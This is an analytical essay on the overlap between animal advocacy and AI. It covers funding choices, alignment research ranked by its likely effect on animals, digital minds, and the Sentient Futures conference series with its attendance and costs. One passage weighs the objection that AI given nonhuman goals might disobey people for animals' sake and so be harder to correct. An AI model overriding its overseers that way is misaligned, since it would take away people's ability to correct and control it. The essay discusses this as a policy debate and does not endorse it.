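An AI safety team with money for one project picks A, and an animal team picks B. Neither picks C, although it does the most good overall. Berger writes that his organisation tries to make an extra dollar do equal good "within and sometimes across" cause areas. Comparing projects across areas could lead a funder to choose C, but only if someone notices it and agrees that the two benefits belong on one scale. A sceptic could also reply that no project like C exists, and that real joint projects score something like 1 and 3. The example shows only that coming second on both lists isn't a good reason to reject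 a project.

A different doubt is that the work is premature. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare*, which announced a new team for the purpose in mid-2026, sets out when changing the values of AI systems would matter:

- **If AI remains a tool,** the effect would be small. Freely available models follow the leading ones by about eight months, so people could soon adapt a capable model to whatever values they already have.
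- **If people make the decisions with advice from a few companies' models,** those models' values would matter moderately.
- **If AI systems take over decisions,** their values would determine how animals live.

The sceptics' case therefore depends on which outcome one expects. Someone who expects the first should probably keep campaigning for hens, but someone who thinks the third has even a modest chance has a reason to act early, because influence over the systems could end once they start designing their successors.

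Anima International uses a story it credits to Tse to argue for acting early. In 1935, an animal advocate hears about farmers who keep chickens in indoor cages. The method seems unlikely to last, because the birds lack vitamin D and catch diseases, so the advocate keeps helping carthorses and stray dogs. Farmers then solve the problems with fortified feed, ultraviolet lamps, antibiotics and selective breeding, and factory farming becomes entrenched.

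The story shows how specialists in current suffering can miss suffering that is still to come. It is a less useful guide to action, because it is about an industry that succeeded. An advocate in 1935 who worried about every new farming method would have wasted most of the effort, and it isn't clear that an early campaign would have stopped the cages. Anima International admits that advocates could avoid basic questions about what kind of world they want because they lacked the power to bring it about.

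Anima International also dates the earliest effort to bring animal welfare into AI alignment to barely a year before its announcement. Such efforts began earlier, since Ziesche published his paper in 2021 and Anima says it had been exploring the subject itself since 2024. The mistake may be a sign that little of the earlier academic work reached campaigners.

### Would it matter which alignment research people fund?

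A forum contributor who isn't an alignment researcher tried to work out which kinds of alignment research would be good for animals and other nonhumans. The ranking covers 12 categories:

| Likely effect on nonhumans | Kind of research |
|---|---|
| Good | Alignment theory; cooperation among many agents |
| Somewhat good | Shaping a model's character, for example with a constitution |
| Little either way | Control and safeguards; most evaluations; making systems pursue their goals in moderation |
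| Unclear | Interpretability; using AI to supervise AI; honesty; selecting training data; systems that are safe by design |
| Bad | Repeated adjustment to people's preferences, as in RLHF |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would be bad for animals because users' ratings would train models not to mention them unasked. Interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model, could have a similar effect. It may help a company detect a dangerous goal, but it could also help the company find and remove a concern for chickens that annoys customers.

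The favourable verdict on theory rests on an intuition that a proper solution to alignment would have to respect all beings' preferences. This seems doubtful, because Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is one of the most theoretical alignment proposals, and it extrapolates only from humans. Cooperation has a similar weakness, which the contributor acknowledges. A framework for cooperation among agents might leave out chickens because they can't negotiate.

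The contributor also doubts that the ranking matters much, and puts the chance that all of today's research agendas together will solve alignment at under 5%. Changes to constitutions and tests of animal welfare look easy but unlikely to affect a superintelligence, while theoretical work might affect one but is very hard. A funder who accepts this has few good projects to choose from. But that conclusion depends heavily on the 5% estimate. If current methods have, say, an even chance of carrying over to much more capable systems, the easy work becomes a good investment.

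There is also some evidence that the easier work can get results. Anima International, an animal advocacy group, says it led the successful push to include animal welfare in the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that its existing experience of lobbying companies and lawmakers helped. The gain is small, since the code doesn't require companies to act on animal welfare.

### Do digital minds help animals or compete with them?

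Digital minds are present or future AI systems that are sentient. They gave people in both fields a common subject, because anyone who asks whether a machine could suffer soon needs a view about which beings matter and how to judge minds unlike our own.

Jeff Sebo's work at New York University combines the two subjects. In *Jeff Sebo* (2025), an interview for Examining Ethics, he describes directing a centre that studies insects, other invertebrates and AI systems, and helping to run a programme on wild animals. He argues that a realistic chance of mattering is enough to earn a being some consideration, which applies to animals and AI systems alike. The science also overlaps, because researchers looking for signs of sentience in machines can learn from decades of work on animals. A donor interested in digital minds could therefore end up funding research on animals such as crabs.

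Sebo's argument also implies that many more kinds of beings might deserve moral consideration. He discusses the objection that these might include plants, fungi and microscopic organisms, and replies that people can learn to consider them all without being overwhelmed. Even if they can, money spent on one group of beings isn't available for another, and digital minds have a particular advantage when donors multiply the probability that beings matter by how many of them there could be.

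Suppose a donor expects a quadrillion digital minds to exist one day and gives each a 1% chance of being sentient. The expected number of sentient ones is

10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹³

which is over a hundred times the 88 billion land animals slaughtered in 2024. The inputs are invented, and an animal advocate could reach similar totals by assuming that farming spreads to other planets. But a donor who reasons this way about machines will find today's hens a small item, however certain their suffering is.

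The survey results suggest that concern for digital minds is more common on the AI side of the movement. Pedersen and Moss asked respondents whether they agreed that most expected future value comes from the experiences of digital or other nonbiological minds. Respondents were mildly sceptical on average, and those who agreed tended to prioritise AI risks. The statement is extreme, though, and someone concerned about both digital minds and animals could easily reject it.

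It is hard to tell whether digital minds have drawn money away from animal work. Coefficient Giving doesn't list digital minds separately in its account of AI and biosecurity spending, so those totals may or may not include grants for them. The Sentience Institute is perhaps the most telling case. It has studied both factory farming and the moral status of AI, but when it asked for more funding, it had no project solely about how AI affects animals. This suggests that interest in digital minds doesn't automatically lead people to study AI's effects on animals, even when they have experience with both subjects.

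## Which groups and conferences formed around the subject, and how far do they reach?

Since 2023 a small community has tried to connect work on animals with work on AI. Its members held six conferences between October 2023 and February 2026, the largest with nearly 550 participants, more than half of them online. The conferences have drawn animal advocates, philosophers and some people from AI safety, but the community seems to have had little contact with the researchers who publish at FAccT and AIES.

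### Six conferences

The NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program (2023) held an early meeting, an afternoon workshop on animal and AI consciousness, in New York on 26 June 2023. Princeton University hosted a full conference that October. In *AI and animals*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews calls it the first on the ethics of animals and AI. Singer, Tse, Bossert and Hagendorff, who had written *Speciesist bias in AI* together, organised it. Princeton University's *Artificial Intelligence, Conscious Machines, and Animals* lists 15 speakers, including Mancini, Bostrom and Sebo. Most participants were philosophers, and the lectures and panels ran in a single track. The conference's subtitle, "Broadening AI Ethics", shows that the organisers were addressing that field. Princeton doesn't seem to have published the attendance or the cost.

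Singer was about to retire from Princeton, and none of the organisers planned a second conference. Constance Li, an animal advocate, learned this in an online channel for attendees and got permission to run one herself. She held it at the London School of Economics (LSE) on 3 June 2024. In her retrospective, *AI, Animals, and Digital Minds 2024*, Li counts about 130 participants from more than 260 applications. Between 50 and 60 were at LSE, 10 to 15 watched together at another London venue, and 50 to 70 joined by Zoom.

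About 40 people stayed for a two-day "unconference", where participants pitched topics to the group and ran two or three half-hour discussions at a time. Many of those who stayed to the end preferred this to the lectures. They also told Li that academics had come away with ideas for papers, but advocates had no practical next steps.

The third conference was much bigger, with about 250 people attending in person. AI for Animals, which Li founded in 2023 and renamed Sentient Futures in 2025, held it at the University of California, Berkeley, on 1 and 2 March 2025. Volunteers did most of the organising, led by Li, Santeri Tani and Sankalpa Ghose, who was first author on *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI*. The 81 sessions covered farm technology, animal communication, legal standing and digital minds, with talks by Singer and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Registration fees covered about $23,000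 of the $74,000 cost.

The group returned to London from 30 May to 1 June 2025. Sentient Futures put total attendance at almost 900, but this figure counts each of more than 750 YouTube livestream views as a person. About 115 people, including speakers and volunteers, came to University College London on the first day. Up to 60 joined the weekend unconference, many of whom had presumably also come on the first day, and just over 20 took part in a separate online unconference.

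The New York event, on 9 and 10 October 2025, was smaller and had no formal conference day. According to Sentient Futures (2025), more than 90 people attended, and there were 18 short talks and 22 participant-organised sessions. *Sentient Futures Summit Bay Area 2026* (Woodward, 2025) gives an expected attendance of 200 to 300 for the San Francisco event on 6 to 8 February 2026. Sentient Futures doesn't seem to have published a final count.

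| Conference | In person | Online | Cost | Timing relative to EA Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton, October 2023 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not paired |
| London, June 2024 | 60–75 | 50–70 | Under $6,000 | The day after |
| Berkeley, March 2025 | About 250 | About 300 | $74,000 | A week after |
| London, May–June 2025 | About 115 on the first day | Over 750 views | $36,000 | The weekend before |
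| New York, October 2025 | Over 90 | None reported | $20,109 | Ended as it began |
| San Francisco, February 2026 | 200–300 expected | Not published | Not published | The weekend before |

(EA Global is effective altruism's main series of conferences.)

The three events of 2025 cost about $130,000 in total. Coefficient Giving committed roughly 2,700 times as much to AI safety that year.

In *Sentient Futures Summit Bay Area 2027*, Li and Zoe L (2026) announce another San Francisco summit for 12 to 14 March 2027. They call it the seventh conference in the series, which matches the table if they count Princeton as the first.

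### Who runs Sentient Futures, and who pays?

Sentient Futures says it aims to build a field that can steer the future towards the welfare of all sentient beings. Besides the conferences, it runs an online community and publishes a monthly newsletter, which started with 232 subscribers in 2024.

Li founded AI for Animals in her spare time. She had become an animal advocate at 12 and later chose a career as a physician, planning to give away much of what she earned. Before starting the group, she helped found Hive, an online community for animal advocates. In June 2024 she still needed $48,000, or 46% of the total, to pay one person full-time for a year.

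Li also paid for the 2024 London conference herself. She wrote on a Manifund crowdfunding page, *AI, Animals, and Digital Minds 2024 Conference and Retreat*, that she had approached four grantmakers in effective altruism, AI safety and animal welfare without much success. Attendees gave $250. She hadn't applied to the EA Animal Welfare Fund because the application takes a long time and her earlier results gave her little hope of success. Hers is only one case, so it can't show how often people decide not to apply partly because they expect a refusal.

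By 2025 the money came from more sources. For the London events, the group used £7,500 it had set aside, a £9,000 gift from one donor and nearly £9,500 from ticket sales. It spent just under £27,000, slightly more than it had. The group still relied mostly on volunteers to plan and staff the events.

In mid-2024, Li's online coalition on AI and animals had more than 120 members, but only five to seven usually came to its monthly meeting. Those attendees did complete 50% to 80% of their self-assigned tasks by the next meeting.

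The group has since put more effort into training people. On 7 May 2026 it held *Project Incubator Showcase, Day 2* (2026), an online event where participants in its first eight-week incubator presented 20 early projects on AI and animals. Several projects tested language models, including one meant to measure models' actual beliefs about animal welfare. A second incubator was due in the autumn. It is too early to know how many of the 20 projects will last.

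One reader complained that the group's website didn't explain what work was happening or how animals would benefit. Someone from the group answered that it wasn't mainly trying to convince the public, or even other animal advocates. That may be a sensible use of a small budget, and it means a low public profile isn't in itself a failure. The group does need to reach the people who build, study or regulate AI.

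### Other groups

Several other organisations now work on animals and AI, and they do quite different things:

- **Open Paws** builds freely available AI tools for animal rights groups and gives them technical help. When it launched, Tucker (2024), in *The Potential Impact of AI in Animal Advocacy*, estimated that it would save 20 to 70 animal lives per dollar. He was asking for donations at the time, and the group was too new to have results.
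- **Anima International** has a team working on the values of AI systems.
- **CaML** tests models and trains them on documents about compassion.
- **Animal Ethics** writes about alignment and has produced a documentary. According to Plant Based News' *AI And Animals*, the film warns that there is only a "limited window of time" to influence how AI affects animals. Singer, Sebo and the LSE philosopher Jonathan Birch appear in it.
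- **Earth Species Project** uses AI to study how animals communicate.
- **Electric Sheep** runs the Futurekind Fellowship, which pairs newcomers with mentors.
- **University centres** provide an academic base. The NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program holds talks on animal and artificial minds, at least one with support from a local effective altruism group. At LSE, the Jeremy Coller Centre for Animal Sentience is organising a conference in London for May 2027.

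Many of the same people are involved in several of these efforts. Birch spoke at Princeton, found the room for the 2024 conference, opened the 2025 one and appears in the documentary. Singer and Sebo have been involved in nearly as many. The number of organisations therefore makes the field look larger than it is, though new fields often depend on a few people.

Earth Species Project is an exception, because its staff don't usually work with animal advocates or effective altruists. Someone from the project was in the audience at Princeton, and the project then gave talks in London and Berkeley. It gained an audience for its research but doesn't necessarily share the other groups' goals. Andrews asked in her talk at Princeton whether the promise of "translating" animal communication justifies the risks.

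Animal groups in the San Francisco area also lack a shared place to work. Mox, the coworking space that hosted the 2026 summit, is planning an animal welfare hub with Sentient Futures. According to its proposal, AI safety already has three shared workspaces in the area, including Mox.

### Two aims

The organisers of the 2025 London events wanted to use AI to help animals now, and to make powerful AI turn out better for all sentient beings, whether they have brains or run on computers.

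The first aim doesn't require an AI system to care about animals. Software that replaces a toxicity test on mice spares the mice regardless of its designers' values. The second aim depends on the goals companies give their systems and the rules governments make. Someone could work hard on either aim and think the other is a waste of time.

People who share the first aim also disagree with each other. At the London conference, the animal welfare scientist Marian Dawkins said she wanted AI on farms to help show that animals are healthy and have what they want, though she noted that farmers doubt whether better welfare would pay. Plant Based News' *AI Caught In ‘Tug-Of-War’ Between Animal Agriculture And Advocacy* reports that Sam Tucker, who launched Open Paws, wants to make it hard to use AI in factory farming at all. Both hope to help hens, but Dawkins's approach may improve the birds' lives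 while also prolonging the use of sheds that Tucker wants closed.

The conferences have at least led people to argue about the subject in person. Amber Sheldon, a doctoral student at Brown University, wrote part of her dissertation to rebut Walter Veit's Princeton talk on farm monitoring, and the two then discussed their views on a panel in London.

The second aim has drawn a more basic objection from inside AI safety. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS, donated to the 2024 conference after it took place. He wrote on Manifund that he didn't want anyone to align the first very powerful AI systems with nonhuman interests. He expects their arrival to be a dangerous time, and thinks additional goals would make it harder to keep the systems "corrigible", meaning open to correction by democratic institutions. He would rather build corrigible AI first, avoid locking in anyone's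 values, and leave the question of how nonhumans should flourish to a "long reflection", a period of careful inquiry after the danger has passed.

Bob Fischer had raised a similar problem at the conference itself, in a talk called "Animal Friendly AI = Misaligned AI". Li said the talk had introduced the idea to her community, and she passed Kidd's comments on to her coalition. This is one of the few recorded exchanges in which someone from AI safety raised a serious objection and the organisers engaged with it.

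Kidd's objection is strong against an AI system that would disobey people for the sake of animals. It seems much weaker against a chatbot that mentions how hens live, or a booking system that warns a customer about a bullfight, because people can correct either system as easily as before. His plan also depends on the long reflection happening, and farmed animals will gain nothing from waiting if it never does.

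Kidd based his donation on his estimate that about a quarter of the sessions dealt with digital minds. A quarter of the roughly $5,500 cost was $1,375, which he rounded up to $1,500. He supported animal welfare and had no objection to using AI to improve it, but he expected animal welfare donors to pay for the animal sessions, which he thought they would find relatively easy to fund. Li had already tried several grantmakers.

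Digital minds complicate the second aim further. Adrià Moret told the London audience that methods for making AI safe, such as restricting its behaviour, might harm AI systems, if they can be harmed. In other sessions, people debated whether present factory farming matters more than future digital suffering. Participants in 2024 had already wondered whether animals and digital minds belonged together. A joint community gave each subject more people and resources, but its lack of focus could drive some people away.

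Machines seem to be taking up more of the programme. Kidd estimated that they accounted for a quarter of the sessions in 2024. The published list of short talks for New York in 2025 has eight on the animal day and eight on the digital minds day. After the London events, Sentient Futures concluded that the community needed "less breadth and more depth", and it gave animals a separate day at the 2026 incubator showcase. The LSE centre is stricter. For its 2027 conference, it will give priority to proposals that connect animal sentience with AI, but it won't accept any that are purely about whether AI could be sentient.

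### Who comes from AI companies and AI ethics?

The best-known guest from an AI company is Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic. Sentient Futures named him as an attendee before the 2026 summit and lists him and Richard Ren of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, as tentative attendees for 2027. An advance guest list doesn't prove that anyone came, but some people from companies have certainly taken part, including two Google researchers, Winnie Street and Geoff Keeling, who spoke on a panel in London.

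Their panel was about whether AI systems can be moral agents or moral patients. Street's Berkeley talk drew on animals for methods of assessing sentience in language models. Kidd paid only for sessions on AI sentience. So people from the AI side may attend mainly to hear about AI, much as writers on AI ethics have given more attention to machines than to animals. But they will probably hear about farmed fish as well, which is an argument for keeping the subjects together.

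For future conferences, the organisers wanted more policymakers, more people with ties to industry and "above all people with expertise in AI", whether in safety, governance, ethics or building new systems.

AI ethics has been harder to reach. Hardly any of the published talk titles since 2024 concern fairness, transparency or accountability, the usual subjects at FAccT. Princeton's conference addressed AI ethicists in its subtitle, but later conferences have targeted effective altruists and people in AI safety more. The shift may simply reflect who took over the organising.

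FAccT was almost certainly larger than these events in 2025, but the gap may not be enormous. If one author of each of its 206 papers attended, that would be about 200 people, not far below the 250 who came to Berkeley, and FAccT also draws co-authors and people without papers. The bigger difference is that FAccT participants produce peer-reviewed papers that other researchers can cite and build on, while the Sentient Futures events mostly produce recordings, contacts and plans.

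Some of the contacts have produced work. One conversation at the 2024 retreat led to $45,000 for a project. Thomas Manandhar-Richardson, a data scientist at Bryant Research, began a paper with Birch and one of his doctoral students on what animal welfare researchers think their field is for. He said they would never have met without the event. In New York, an attendee found a collaborator for a project on including nonhuman welfare in alignment.

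The feedback surveys are less informative. In New York, 26 of 31 respondents said they had made at least one connection that might help their work, but about two-thirds of the attendees didn't answer. In London, around 80% of respondents to the conference and unconference surveys reported a slight or moderate change in their thinking, and only 15% reported a major one. The organisers had expected more change. Perhaps most of the audience already agreed with the speakers, although few conferences transform people's views.

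The clearest contribution to mainstream AI ethics is still the FAccT paper on AnimalHarmBench, which AI for Animals supported. Influence on companies is harder to trace. In a newsletter on farmed animals, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) suggested that advocates ask AI companies to adopt a principle of increasing the wellbeing of all sentient beings, to tell raters to choose the answer that least harms animals, and to add works on animal welfare to the texts that guide models, such as Anthropic's. Anthropic has since mentioned animals in its constitution, which comes close to the first request, but there is no public evidence that the newsletter, the conferences or anyone who attended them caused this.

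### Does meeting beside EA Global widen the audience?

Every conference since 2024 has taken place close to EA Global. By late 2025 Sentient Futures (2025) was calling this a tradition and said it would continue.

The timing lets people who have already paid to travel attend for the price of a ticket, and one participant in 2024 thought this had helped to bring in people from outside the UK. EA Global also attracts many people in AI safety, whom an animal conference might never reach on its own. About 150 people came to the party that Sentient Futures held in New York after EA Global, well over the number at its own conference, and many were new to the group.

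Starting the 2024 conference the day after EA Global ended also had drawbacks, as some people were too tired to attend all of it or fell ill. Li considered holding the next one before EA Global instead, and the group did so in London in 2025, inviting speakers to *AI, Animals, & Digital Minds 2025* for the weekend before it.

The larger problem is that a fairness researcher in Toronto or an engineer who writes software for chicken sheds has no particular reason to attend EA Global. The pairing therefore reaches more people within effective altruism, especially in AI safety, but does little to bring in people from outside it. That is still worth doing because the movement's own animal and AI work was separate, although it can't fix the neglect of animals in AI ethics.

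One evening in spring 2025, 86 people met in San Francisco for *Cross-Movement Learning*, an event Sentient Futures held with the charity Mercy for Animals. They discussed how animal campaigners had won concessions from powerful companies and what AI safety advocates could learn from them. This gave people in AI safety a reason to come even if they didn't already care about animals.

Organisers could test the effect of the timing by holding one event alongside FAccT or AIES and asking attendees which conferences they usually go to. If AI ethicists came, the separation would seem to be mostly due to scheduling and a lack of contacts; otherwise, lack of interest would be a better explanation. The LSE conference in 2027 may offer a partial test, because a university centre is organising it for researchers on animal sentience.

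### Press coverage

On 23 March, MIT Technology Review published an article about the 2026 San Francisco meeting. AInauten's *The Bay Area’s animal welfare movement wants to recruit AI* (2026) summarises it under the original headline. Plant Based News readers mostly care about animals already, while MIT Technology Review reaches people who work in technology and may never have heard of the subject. But one article about a meeting of animal advocates doesn't mean that the people building AI have taken up their concerns.

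Some interest in AI and animals has also developed outside these conferences. WFTV's *Orlando’s Pet Alliance helps develop AI guidelines for animal shelters* (October 2026) reported that a Florida shelter charity had joined other organisations at a separate summit to draft a national charter for the responsible use of AI in animal welfare. Shelters have staff, budgets and public trust that a volunteer group lacks, so a charter could change what they do fairly quickly. However, most of the animals it would affect are pets, and AI's largest effects are likely to be on chickens and fish.
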